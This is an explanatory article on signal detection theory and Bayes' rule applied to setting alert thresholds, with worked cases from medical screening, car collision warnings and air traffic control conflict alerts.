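# Setting alert thresholds: signal detection theory, base rates and false alarms

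## How a threshold and a base rate decide what an alert is worth

An alerting system monitors a process for signs of danger and warns a person when the signs are strong enough. Examples include smoke detectors, collision warnings in cars and aircraft, bedside monitors in hospitals, intrusion detectors on computer networks and programs that screen what AI systems do. Somebody has to set each system's threshold, which is how strong the signs must be to trigger a warning. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real dangers. Signal detection theory is the branch of statistics that describes this tradeoff. Together with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, it explains why most warnings of a rare danger are false even when the equipment is very good.

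Signal detection theory comes from radar, where an operator has to tell a faint echo from random noise. The Association for Psychological Science's award profile *John Swets* traces the idea to the radar experts of the Second World War. In the 1950s, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group wrote the mathematics of an ideal detector. The psychologists David Green and John Swets helped turn it into a general theory of how people detect sounds and other stimuli, and their 1966 textbook became the standard reference. Engineers also took up the theory, and Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, call it the basis of alerting theory.

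### Evidence, threshold and four outcomes

Suppose a system combines everything it can measure about a situation into one number, and higher numbers suggest danger. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 45 therefore means the eye is diseased, and a reading of 5 means it is healthy. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, and reading the instrument more carefully will not help to tell them apart.

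The threshold, also called the criterion, is the amount of evidence at which the system alerts. There are four possible outcomes. A dangerous situation is a hit if the evidence is above the threshold and a miss if it is below. A harmless situation is a false alarm if the evidence is above the threshold and a correct silence if it is below. Two numbers describe all four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of dangerous situations in which the system alerts, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations in which it alerts. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate.

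Because the two distributions overlap, moving the threshold raises or lowers the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms. A radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of 100 cancers and alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. At a threshold of 2%, the radiologist would, with no change in skill, catch 95 of the cancers and alarm 50 of the healthy women.

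Psychologists have produced the same effect with money. Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, describes experiments in which people listened for a weak sound and pressed "yes" or "no". When a hit earned a dollar and a false alarm cost next to nothing, they pressed "yes" freely, and both hits and false alarms rose. When a hit earned ten cents and a false alarm cost a dollar, both fell. The sound stayed the same, and the listeners' hearing presumably did too, so the payoffs changed only their criterion for pressing "yes".

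The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the system never alerts, to the top right, where it always does. A detector no better than a coin toss has a straight diagonal curve, and better detectors have curves that bow up towards the top left. The slope of the curve at a given threshold equals the likelihood ratio there, meaning how many times more likely that exact amount of evidence is in a dangerous situation than in a harmless one. The best threshold is the one where the slope equals a particular value, discussed below.

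How far the curve bows depends on how well the evidence separates danger from its absence. The usual measure is discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"): the distance between the average evidence in dangerous and in harmless situations, in standard deviations. If both distributions are bell curves of the same width, d′ follows directly from the two rates. Convert each rate to its position on the standard bell curve and subtract:

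d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For the radiologist with the 5% threshold, this gives 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7. For the 2% threshold, it gives 1.64 − 0, or about 1.6. The two pairs of rates lie on almost the same curve, although they look as if they came from two different radiologists.

Metz (1979) explains in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* why the share of correct decisions is not enough to judge a test. If 5% of patients have a disease, a doctor who ignores all evidence and declares everybody healthy is right 95% of the time. Metz also compares two imaginary tests on the same 1,200 patients, 200 of them ill. Test A finds 140 of the ill and wrongly flags 100 of the healthy, while test B finds 80 and wrongly flags 40. Both are right in 87% of cases, but a hospital would not consider them equally good, because test A finds 60 more ill patients and raises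 60 more false alarms.

### What share of the alerts is true

The hit rate and the false alarm rate both start from the truth and give the probability of an alert. A person who hears the alarm needs the reverse, the probability that the danger is real given that the system has alerted. This is the posterior probability of an alert, also known as precision or positive predictive value. It depends on a third number, the base rate p, which is how often the danger is present among all the situations the system examines. Bayes' rule connects them:

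posterior probability = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

The numerator is the share of all situations that produce a true alert, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert.

If a danger is present in one of every 100,000 situations, ten million situations contain 100 dangers and 9,999,900 harmless cases. A system with a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches 99 of the dangers and raises 99,999 false alarms. So 99 of its 100,098 alerts are true, or about one in 1,000. A system that never alerted would be right 99.999% of the time, against 99% for this one, so Metz's "accuracy" is a poor measure here.

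The rule is easier to remember as odds. The odds of danger after an alert are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. Here that ratio is 99, so the alert raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000. The alert is therefore strong evidence, and a person who dismisses it as "99.9% wrong" ignores a nearly hundredfold increase in risk, although the risk is still very low because it started so low.

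Swets and colleagues cite a real proposal with worse odds. In the 1980s, the US Federal Aviation Administration considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage. With a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for each bomb found. By Bayes' rule, that estimate implies about one bomb in 95 million bags. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies the same arithmetic to cars.

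The false alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that trigger an alert, but people also use the phrase for the share of alerts that are false, which causes much confusion. In the example above, the false alarm rate is 1% and the share of false alerts is 99.9%, so a vendor can quote the first figure and an operator the second, and both are right. The share of false alerts depends on the base rate, so it rises when the same equipment moves to a place where the danger is rarer, while the false alarm rate stays the same, at least as long as the harmless situations are similar in both places.

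The share of alerts that were false is also easier to calculate than the false alarm rate. It requires only a log of past alerts and knowledge of which were real. The false alarm rate also requires a count of the harmless situations in which no alert was raised, and it is often unclear what to count. Glahn (2005), in *Tornado-Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, raises this problem for tornado warnings: the number of possible "no tornado" forecasts is enormous unless somebody defines a condition that reduces it to something plausible. A monitor that checks a patient every second has 86,400 chances a day to give a false alarm, so a rate that sounds tiny per check can produce an unbearable number of false alarms per shift. A base rate or false alarm rate means little without its unit (per second, per flight, per bag).

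### Where the threshold should go

If most alerts will be false whatever happens, the designer needs some other standard than the share of true ones. Decision theory supplies it by way of costs. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that the evidence in some situation puts the probability of danger at P. Staying silent has an expected cost of P × C_miss. Alerting has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FA. Alerting is cheaper whenever

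P > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the lowest probability of danger at which an alert is worth giving. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 1%, so the system should alert even when the evidence leaves a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

A detector measures evidence, though, and not P. Using the odds form of Bayes' rule to translate P back into evidence turns the condition into a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The system should alert when

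likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_miss]

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published this result in 1954. The first bracket is the odds against danger before any evidence, so a rarer danger requires a stricter threshold. The second bracket lowers the threshold when misses do a lot of harm. Since the likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve, the best operating point is where that slope equals the threshold.

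The costs of a miss and a false alarm must both be measured as differences from the correct outcome. This is why the formula Swets and colleagues use has four terms. It adds the forgone benefit of a correct silence to the cost of a false alarm, and the forgone benefit of a hit to the cost of a miss. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a cost table in which an undetected disease costs 95 units, a detected and treated one 15, an unneeded intervention 5, and leaving a healthy person alone nothing. The miss therefore costs 95 − 15 = 80 and the false alarm 5 − 0 = 5, so the break-even probability is 5/(5 + 80), about 6%. Using the raw 95 would give 5%. The error is larger when acting on the alert does little to reduce the harm. If treatment lowered the cost of a detected disease only to 85, a miss would cost just 10 more than a hit, and the break-even probability would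 be 33%.

The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) shows how the base rate changes the best threshold, using the example of a slow-growing cancer. Early detection gains half a year of life and a false alarm loses a twentieth of a year. Where 10% of the population has the disease, the best threshold gives a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, and about a third of positive results are true. If the same threshold were used where only 1% has the disease, fewer than one in 20 positive results would be true. The best threshold for that population is stricter, with a hit rate of 42% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. About 30% of positive results are then true, which almost makes up for the tenfold drop in the base rate, but the test misses more than half of the cancers.

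In practice, people often keep the old threshold. Swets and colleagues report that manufacturers of early HIV tests chose their thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and that nobody changed them when clinics began to use the tests on people. The same thresholds applied to groups in which between 30 and 45,000 of every 100,000 people were infected. If each kind of error did the same harm in every group, the best likelihood ratio for an alert would have ranged from about 3,000 in the least infected group to about 1 in the most infected. Two equally accurate tests had quite different thresholds. One caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and the other caught 92% with a rate of 5%.

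The hard part is putting numbers on how bad a miss and a false alarm are, which statistics can't settle. Scurich (2022), in a report on screening air passengers, treats the acceptable balance between the two errors as a value judgment that the theory can combine with the base rate but cannot supply. Officials tend to avoid stating such judgments. Swets and colleagues remark that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital may detain to prevent the release of one violent person. A designer who would rather not assign these numbers can set a maximum false alarm rate and choose the threshold that gives the most hits within it. But every threshold implies some ratio between the harms of the two errors, which the designer can calculate by working backwards through the formula.

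A decision can also have more than one threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making (1980)* derives two for a doctor who can treat a patient, order a test first, or do nothing. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor does nothing, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats at once, and in between the test is worth its risks. Many alerting systems also have two levels, a caution that prompts a closer look and a warning that requires action. The caution can have a low threshold because a false caution does much less harm than a false warning.

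### A worked case in which nearly all alerts are false

Suppose that one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, that a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and that d′ is 3, which is a good detector by most standards. The formula puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 9,999/1,000, or almost exactly 10. To find where that lies on the evidence scale, set the average of the harmless situations at 0 and the average of the dangerous ones at 3. For two bell curves of equal width the position is

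threshold = d′/2 + ln(likelihood ratio)/d′ = 1.5 + 2.30/3 ≈ 2.27

About 77% of the dangerous distribution and about 1.2% of the harmless one lie above the threshold of 2.27. In a million situations, 100 of them dangerous, this threshold produces 77 hits, 23 misses and about 11,700 false alarms, so about one alert in 150 is true.

This system is the best that can be done with this evidence at these costs, although many operators would call it broken. If one false alarm costs 1 unit, the 23 misses and 11,700 false alarms add up to about 34,900 units. With no system, the 100 misses would cost 100,000 units. The table compares this system with other thresholds, and with better detectors whose thresholds are also set by the formula.

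| d′ | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | Total cost per million situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 99% | 25% | 1 in 2,500 | 251,000 |
| 3 | 2.27 (best) | 77% | 1.2% | 1 in 150 | 34,900 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 10.5% | 0.001% | 1 in 2 | 89,500 |
| 4 | 2.58 (best) | 92% | 0.5% | 1 in 55 | 12,700 |
| 5 | 2.96 (best) | 98% | 0.15% | 1 in 17 | 3,600 |

If a manager requires at least half of all alerts to be true, the result is the third row, a system that misses nine dangers in ten and is hardly better than none. According to the formula, that threshold would be right only if a miss were about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring the system to catch 99% of dangers gives the first row, which is worse than having no system and would be right only if a miss were some 120,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning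 systems commonly set this second kind of requirement, demanding a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms.

At the best threshold, the weakest alerts have a one in 1,001 probability of danger, which is the break-even probability for these costs. The figure of one in 150 is an average over all alerts, including those with much stronger evidence. Operators who complain about the share of false alerts are complaining about that average, but the right threshold depends on the probability of danger in the weakest alerts.

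For rare diseases, Metz advises keeping the false alarm rate small, because otherwise nearly all positive results will be false and the needless follow-up will burden patients and hospitals. This advice is consistent with the formula. C_FA stands for that burden, and a heavier burden raises the threshold.

A system whose alerts are mostly false can therefore be the correct design if the cost estimates are accurate, but the cost of a false alarm is easy to underestimate. It includes the seconds of attention the alarm takes and any effect on how people respond to the next alert. Swets and colleagues report that US officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. In the worked case, only one in 150 is true. If operators came to ignore half of the alerts at random, they would respond to 38 dangers instead of 77, and the total cost would nearly double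 to about 67,000 units, even if an ignored false alarm cost nothing. The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes that an alert works equally well however many false ones came before.

### Better evidence does what a new threshold cannot

The first three rows of the table keep d′ at 3 and move only the threshold, so more hits come with more false alarms. The last two rows raise d′, and going from 3 to 4 improves both rates. The designer can also use the whole gain to improve just one of them. At the old hit rate of 77%, false alarms fall from about 11,700 to about 540 per million, and at the old false alarm rate, the hit rate rises from 77% to 96%. Even at d′ = 5, 16 of 17 alerts are false, because the danger is so rare and a miss so harmful that weak evidence is still worth acting on.

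Swets and colleagues describe a measured gain of this type. General radiologists read mammograms first in their usual way, and months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With these aids, their hit rate at a 20% false alarm rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the 67% hit rate and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. In tornado forecasting, a graph in the US National Severe Storms Laboratory's *NWS Tornado Warning History* shows detection rising and false alarms declining between 1986 and 2002, with changes in performance around the arrival of new radars and new guidance for forecasters. Moving a threshold cannot raise detection and reduce false alarms together, whichever meaning "false alarm rate" has in the graph.

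Poor thresholds and poor evidence can also occur together. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using electrical eddy currents. Their results covered nearly the whole graph when plotted as hit rate against false alarm rate. Swets and colleagues attribute this spread to two problems. The technicians had no common threshold, so some called almost everything cracked and others almost nothing. Average accuracy also ranged from near perfect at some bases to near chance at others. An agreed threshold would have fixed only the first problem. To fix the second, the weaker bases would have had to adopt the better bases' methods of reading the display.

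All of these calculations assume bell curves, and rare dangers put the threshold far out in the tails, where that assumption is least secure. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collected measured ROC curves from psychology, medicine, weather forecasting and other fields. Bell curves fitted them well, but often with unequal widths, the ratio ranging from about 0.5 to 1.5. In the worked case, if the evidence from harmless situations spread 20% wider than the designer assumed, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 2.27 would be 2.9% instead of 1.2%. The d′ figures are useful for predicting the direction of a change, but to set an actual threshold, a designer needs counts from a great many harmless situations.

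### Sensor errors and nuisance alerts

So far, "false alarm" has meant any alert in a harmless situation, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A smoke detector that goes off without smoke because of a failing circuit has made a sensor error. If it goes off over burnt toast, it has correctly measured smoke above its design limit, but the cook finds the alarm needless. An alert that meets the design criteria but that the operator considers needless or premature is called a nuisance alert.

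For US airliners, the FAA (2022) requires designers to minimize the effects of "false and nuisance alerts". The system must not present inappropriate or unnecessary alerts, and the crew must be able to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert caused by a failure of the alerting function itself. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, makes a similar distinction for cars. An alert can be unnecessary because a sensor error indicated a hazard that was never there, or because a real hazard stopped being a threat.

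A better sensor reduces errors but does little to prevent the alarm set off by toast. To avoid that alarm, the system would need evidence about what the person already knows and is about to do, or it would have to wait. Waiting is a way of raising the threshold, and it uses up time in which the person could still act. Hansman describes a choice between alerting too early, when the operator would have avoided the hazard anyway and learns to distrust the system, and alerting too late, when the accident happens despite the alert. He considers the ordinary ROC curve sufficient for low oil pressure or an engine fire, because the state of the engine is well defined. For traffic, terrain and weather, the outcome also depends on how the vehicle moves next and how the operator responds. Engineers use a related curve for these hazards, the system operating characteristic curve, which includes the effect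 of the avoiding action.

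## Collision warnings in cars

A forward collision warning system uses radar or cameras to monitor the road ahead, and alerts the driver when the car is closing on something it might hit. In 1997 Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba applied base-rate reasoning to these systems in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They accepted that engineers had cheap, reliable radars, and that sensitive alarm systems could combine high hit rates with low false alarm rates. But they worried that, because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms would come before one, and they noted that drivers dislike false warnings.

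The same year, Parasuraman and Riley made this point about automation in general. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause "disuse", their word for the neglect of automation that could have helped. In their view, this often happens because designers ignore the base rate when they balance false alarms against misses.

The arithmetic is easy to check. Whether drivers then stop responding is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed.

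### How rarely a driver needs the warning

Smith and Zhang (2004) give two estimates of the base rate in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a review they wrote at the car-parts maker Delphi for a US government program. One is that an individual has a rear-end collision about once every 25 years. The other is that a vehicle has a 9% chance of running into the back of another in a police-reported collision during its 11.5-year working life, which comes to one such collision in about 128 years of use. The estimates differ partly because many small collisions are never reported to the police. The 25-year figure may also include collisions in which somebody else hits the driver from behind, which a forward warning can't prevent.

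The same review gives early results from a field test of a warning system, in which the first 15 participants received about 1.5 alerts an hour. At that rate, somebody who drives for an hour a day would receive about 13,700 alerts in 25 years, or about 9,100 hours of driving. At most one of those alerts would warn of the driver's rear-end collision. With the police-reported figure, the proportion would be one alert in 70,000.

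To use Bayes' rule here, one has to decide what counts as a situation. Suppose that 100 times an hour the car approaches something ahead and the system has to judge whether to alert. Then 1.5 alerts an hour is a false alarm rate of 1.5%, and one collision in 25 years is a base rate of one in 912,500 approaches. If the system catches 99% of collisions, the posterior probability of an alert is

(0.99 / 912,500) / (0.99 / 912,500 + 0.015) ≈ 0.00007

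or about one in 13,800. The figure of 100 approaches is a guess, but it hardly affects the answer. With 1,000 approaches an hour, the false alarm rate and the base rate would both be ten times lower, and the share of true alerts would stay the same.

The next table keeps the hit rate at 99% and the false alarm rate at 1.5%, and changes only the base rate.

| Collisions per approach | Share of alerts that are true |
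|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 in 912,500 | 1 in 13,800 |

At the top of the table, a tenfold drop in the base rate only halves the share of true alerts, but further down, each tenfold drop cuts it almost tenfold. This matters for testing because a test track or simulator, where staff arrange a hazard every few minutes, belongs near the top of the table, and a private car at the bottom.

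Better sensors alone are unlikely to make even half of the alerts true when the base rate is very low. A hit rate of 99% with a false alarm rate of 1.5% already requires a d′ of about 4.5. For half of the alerts to be true at the lowest base rate in the table, the system could give only one false alarm in about 900,000 approaches, which requires a d′ of about 7 at the same hit rate.

### Why a useful warning has to come early

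Even perfect sensors would leave many false alerts, because the driver needs time to respond. Jones works through the case of a stopped object on a highway. The car is traveling at 60 mph, or 88 feet per second, and can brake at 0.8 g, which is 25.8 feet per second squared. The braking distance is

88² / (2 × 25.8) ≈ 150 feet

The car travels another 88 feet for every second the driver takes to start braking. A quick driver who takes 1.5 seconds therefore needs the alert about 282 feet from the object.

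Designers often express such thresholds as time-to-collision, which is the distance to the hazard divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. It is the time left if nobody brakes or turns. For the quick driver it is 282/88, or 3.2 seconds. Jones also considers drivers who are distracted, or who doubt the alert and look for its cause before acting, and who might take 3 or 6 seconds to respond. They would need the alert at about 414 and 678 feet, or 4.7 and 7.7 seconds before the collision. (Jones's table has 7.2 seconds for the slowest driver, which does not fit the equations.)

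For a driver who has seen the object and means to change lanes, Jones assumes that the car has to move 10 feet sideways and can accelerate sideways at 0.5 g. This takes 1.1 seconds, in which the car travels about 98 feet, so the driver can wait until the object is that close and still miss it. An alert timed for the quick but unaware driver sounds 184 feet before that point, and one timed for the slowest driver sounds 580 feet before it. The system cannot distinguish the attentive driver from the inattentive one, since both are heading for the object at 60 mph, so an alert early enough to save the inattentive driver will also sound for the attentive one. Most drivers are attentive most of the time, so most of these alerts are unnecessary.

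An early alert also requires predicting further ahead. Jones gives the example of a car on a bend that points for a fraction of a second at an object beside the road. A simple algorithm extends the car's path in a straight line and predicts a collision, although the driver is already turning. With another moving vehicle, the system has to predict what the other driver will do. Sensors are also less accurate at long range and may place a roadside object in the car's lane.

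Drivers may prefer late warnings even when early ones work better. Smith and Zhang describe a simulator experiment by Tijerina and colleagues on a related system that warns drivers when they drift out of their lane. Sixty volunteers had to look over their shoulders and count bars while driving. Without warnings, they strayed over the left lane line 10.7 times on average. Late warnings reduced this to 5.7 and early warnings to 2.4, but the volunteers said they preferred the late ones.

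### What drivers made of the alerts

Early research suggested that drivers would tolerate frequent false alerts. In an experiment by Lerner and colleagues that Smith and Zhang review, a device in the participants' cars gave random alerts at rates from one every eight hours to four an hour. Participants earned $4 for pressing a button after an appropriate alert, which came with a flashing light, and lost $1 for responding to an inappropriate one. Even four false alerts an hour scored only 3.85 on an annoyance scale where 5 meant "tolerable" and 9 "extremely annoying". But nobody was in danger, and the $4 rewards made the device far more useful than a real collision warning would seem in an ordinary month.

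Pilot studies for the field test had similar results. Twelve drivers followed a set route with an experimenter in the car and received a total of 92 alerts, most of which were probably nuisance alerts. They rated how often they had received false alerts on a scale from 1 (frequently) to 7 (infrequently), and the average was 5. Later, drivers took the cars home for a week. The alert rate rose to 9.8 per 100 miles, partly because the algorithm issued alerts too readily in cold weather, but the average rating from the first four drivers was still 5.3.

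The field test lasted longer than the week-long pilot and gave a different result. Its first 15 participants received only about 4 alerts per 100 miles, less than half the pilot's rate, but they tended to call the system unreliable. They were uniformly positive about the adaptive cruise control in the same cars, so they did not dislike new equipment in general. Smith and Zhang suspect that the novelty wore off after a week or so, and that drivers then began to judge the system as a product. They also point to the share of nuisance alerts, which was close to 100%. The groups were small and the results are preliminary, but they are a reason to distrust any measure of tolerance from a single session.

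Drivers' opinions of alarms are also distinct from their responses to them. Bliss and Acton (2003), in *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, noted that there was little research on how alarm reliability affects driving. Their experiments, the first with 70 participants, measured how people drove and reacted after alarms of varying reliability.

The cause of false alerts seems to matter as well as their number. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) compared two kinds of false alert in a driving simulator. Some were random, with no threat and nothing the driver could see to explain them. Others were nuisance alerts in the sense used here, given in situations that the algorithm classed as hazardous but the driver did not. The random alerts reduced drivers' trust and their compliance with later warnings, while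 the nuisance alerts increased both.

This result complicates the 1997 argument, because Bayes' rule puts both kinds of unneeded alert in the same term. A driver who hears an alert while closing on a braking truck can see what set it off, and learns that the system detects trucks even if the brakes were never needed. After an alert on an empty road, the driver learns that the system goes off for no reason. Drivers could therefore come to treat two systems with the same posterior probability very differently. Too many nuisance alerts may still be harmful, since the field test's participants lost patience at 1.5 alerts an hour.

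### Whether a mostly false warning is worth having

As in the earlier worked case, a system whose alerts are mostly false can still be worth having if the collisions it prevents outweigh the false alerts. Suppose each false alert costs the driver ten cents' worth of annoyance, so the 13,700 alerts in 25 years cost $1,370. Jones cites estimates that a forward collision warning could eliminate between 37% and 74% of rear-end collisions. The system is then worth having if the one collision would cost more than about $1,850 to $3,700, which a single injury could easily exceed. If a false alert costs a dollar, the collision has to cost $18,500 to $37,000, and the case is much less clear. If drivers ignore half of the true alerts, these break-even collision costs double. A system can pass this test with the wrong threshold, because the right threshold depends on whether the weakest alerts are worth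 giving.

Counting only collisions also makes the system look worse than it is because, as Smith and Zhang observe, near misses warrant an alert too. A driver with one near miss a month would have 300 in 25 years, which raises the share of warranted alerts from one in 13,700 to about one in 45. That share is still small, but the driver would notice a useful alert every month instead of once in 25 years.

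Near misses do not fit well into a theory in which every situation is either dangerous or harmless. Parasuraman and Hancock, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, later worked on this problem with Masalonis. Their paper *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (2000) combined signal detection theory with fuzzy logic, which allows an event to belong to a category to some degree. An approach that ends with a second to spare might then count as half a danger. If all 300 near misses counted as half, about one alert in 90 would be warranted. This figure depends on how the analyst grades near misses, as did the earlier one, which graded them all at zero.

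The 1997 argument therefore shows that nearly all collision alerts will be false, if a "true" alert is one that a crash would otherwise have followed. It does not show that the warnings fail, which would also require drivers to stop responding to the true ones. The experiments suggest that this depends on how often the alerts come and whether the driver can make sense of them. The J2400 design guidelines, which Smith and Zhang cite, recommend fewer than one nuisance alert a week. One a week adds up to 1,300 in 25 years, so a system that only just met the guideline would still give over a thousand nuisance alerts for each collision. The guideline limits how often nuisance alerts occur but sets no minimum for the share of alerts that are true, which the low base rate of collisions keeps small.

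### Staged alerts and evidence about the driver

Designers can make early alerts more bearable by making them quiet. Jones proposes two stages, with an unobtrusive advisory when a crash is possible and a conspicuous warning when it is imminent. A driver who has noticed the advisory should respond faster to the later warning, so the system can delay that warning until the evidence is stronger. Jones would also show where the hazard is, so that the driver finds it faster and can see why an unnecessary alert went off.

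Cazares (2015), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, shows that a second stage of detection can greatly raise the share of alarms that are true if it adds evidence of its own. In an invented example, a cargo scanner checks 10,100 items, of which 100 contain a bomb. It flags 90 of the bombs and 500 harmless items, so 15% of its alarms are true. A second scanner examines only the 590 flagged items, and flags 88 of the 90 bombs and 25 of the 500 harmless items. Both scanners have a false alarm rate of 5%, but 78% of the final alarms are true, mainly because the second scanner works with a base rate of 15% instead of 1%. The second scanner also misses two bombs that the first one flagged. The calculation assumes that the harmless items flagged by the first scanner are no more likely than other harmless items to set off the second. A collision warning system has less time for a second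 check, because cargo can wait while a car at 60 mph travels 88 feet every second.

Jones tested staged alerts in a simulator. Each participant drove with four setups: no alerts, late alerts only, early and late alerts, and early alerts that showed the direction of the hazard together with late ones. While distracted by map-reading and other tasks, participants faced two hazards with each setup, such as an oncoming car turning across their path. They avoided the hazards more effectively with early directional alerts than without early alerts. They also tended to respond sooner and more consistently with early alerts, and said they trusted the staged, directional system.

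Smith had earlier found a similar result with displays on the windshield. Participants, who believed they were evaluating the simulator, followed a car for 12 minutes until it suddenly braked. Displays with two or three stages shortened their braking reaction times, while a one-stage display was statistically no better than none. Both experiments show that staging helps a driver who meets a hazard within minutes. But Jones's participants met eight hazards, so they formed their trust in the system at a base rate that no private driver will experience.

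Another remedy is to monitor whether the driver is paying attention, which was the aim of the program for which Smith and Zhang wrote their review. If the driver is watching the car ahead, the system can delay or omit the alert, and if the driver is looking elsewhere, it can alert sooner. In Jones's example, the designer could then set different distances for two drivers approaching the same object, alerting the attentive one at 282 feet or not at all and the distracted one at 678 feet. But a driver can look ahead without paying attention, and the system might then suppress an alert the driver needed.

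### When the car brakes by itself

Automatic braking does not depend on the driver's response time. In Jones's example, the car can still stop if its brakes come on 150 feet from the object, at a time-to-collision of 1.7 seconds. That is 1.5 seconds later than the latest useful warning to a quick driver, and 6 seconds later than the latest useful warning to the slowest. Many attentive drivers will have braked or turned by then, so the situations that remain are more dangerous on average.

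Automatic braking does more harm than a warning when it activates falsely. A driver can ignore a sound but may not be able to prevent hard braking on a highway, and the car behind may be too close to stop. Under the cost formula, a more harmful false alarm calls for a stricter threshold, which here means braking later.

At 60 mph, a car braking at 0.8 g needs about 150 feet to stop, but an attentive driver who plans to change lanes can wait until the object is 98 feet away before turning. A car that brakes early enough to stop may therefore be braking for a driver who was about to steer around the object. If the system instead waits until 98 feet, when steering can no longer avoid the object, the car can't stop in time either. Braking at 0.8 g from there, it hits the object at about 35 mph instead of 60, with roughly a third of the energy.

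## Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Unlike a car's automatic brakes, a conflict alert in air traffic control has no effect unless someone responds to it. The alert appears on the controller's radar display when a computer predicts that two aircraft will soon lose separation, or come closer together than the rules allow. In the basic method described in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), the program projects each aircraft's position forward for a fixed look-ahead time and alerts if the distance between the two falls to the required minimum at any point. The controller then has to find the aircraft on the display, judge the situation and, if necessary, radio a pilot, who then needs time to turn or climb.

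False alerts may lead controllers to ignore true ones, which the simple threshold formula doesn't account for. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect, after Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. Studies of working controllers have found little sign of it, while some laboratory experiments have found a great deal.

### Compliance and reliance

An alerting system can change people's behavior both when it sounds and when it is silent. Compliance means acting on an alert, while reliance means trusting the silence and attending to something else. Meyer (2001) suggested this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students classified items in a simulated production process with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted their responses to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding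 to worthless warnings until the end, the reverse of the cry wolf effect. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later based a general analysis of warning systems on the same distinction.

A low threshold produces many false alarms and few misses, so it should weaken compliance and strengthen reliance. A high threshold should do the opposite. A controller with too little compliance answers true alerts late or not at all, and one with too much reliance stops searching the radar for conflicts that the program misses. Compliance and reliance may also affect each other. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites experiments in which false alarms reduced both, although its own results fit Meyer's view that false alarms mainly affect compliance and misses mainly affect reliance.

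### What controllers did after real alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry wolf effect in radar recordings from five US facilities. They examined aircraft tracks around 497 conflict alerts and classed 47% of the alerts as false. For each alert, they recorded whether an aircraft changed its trajectory, how soon it did so, and whether the aircraft lost separation. They counted an alert as unanswered if the track showed no change.

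If false alerts led controllers to neglect true ones, facilities with a larger share of false alerts should have had more unanswered true alerts or slower responses. Wickens and colleagues found neither, and they found no link between the share of false alerts and losses of separation. They also found that controllers often acted before the alert came. But the study compared only five facilities, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

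The share of true alerts, 53%, is also far higher than the one in 13,800 calculated for car collision warnings. One reason is that the air traffic alerts predict a loss of separation, which has a much higher base rate than a collision.

Allendoerfer and colleagues used voice recordings as well as radar data, so they could count a spoken warning to a pilot as a response even if no aircraft turned. FAA managers had requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. For 607 conflict alerts, the researchers checked whether the controller had said anything relevant to the pilots or to another controller. Controllers gave no response to 62% of the alerts in en-route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports.

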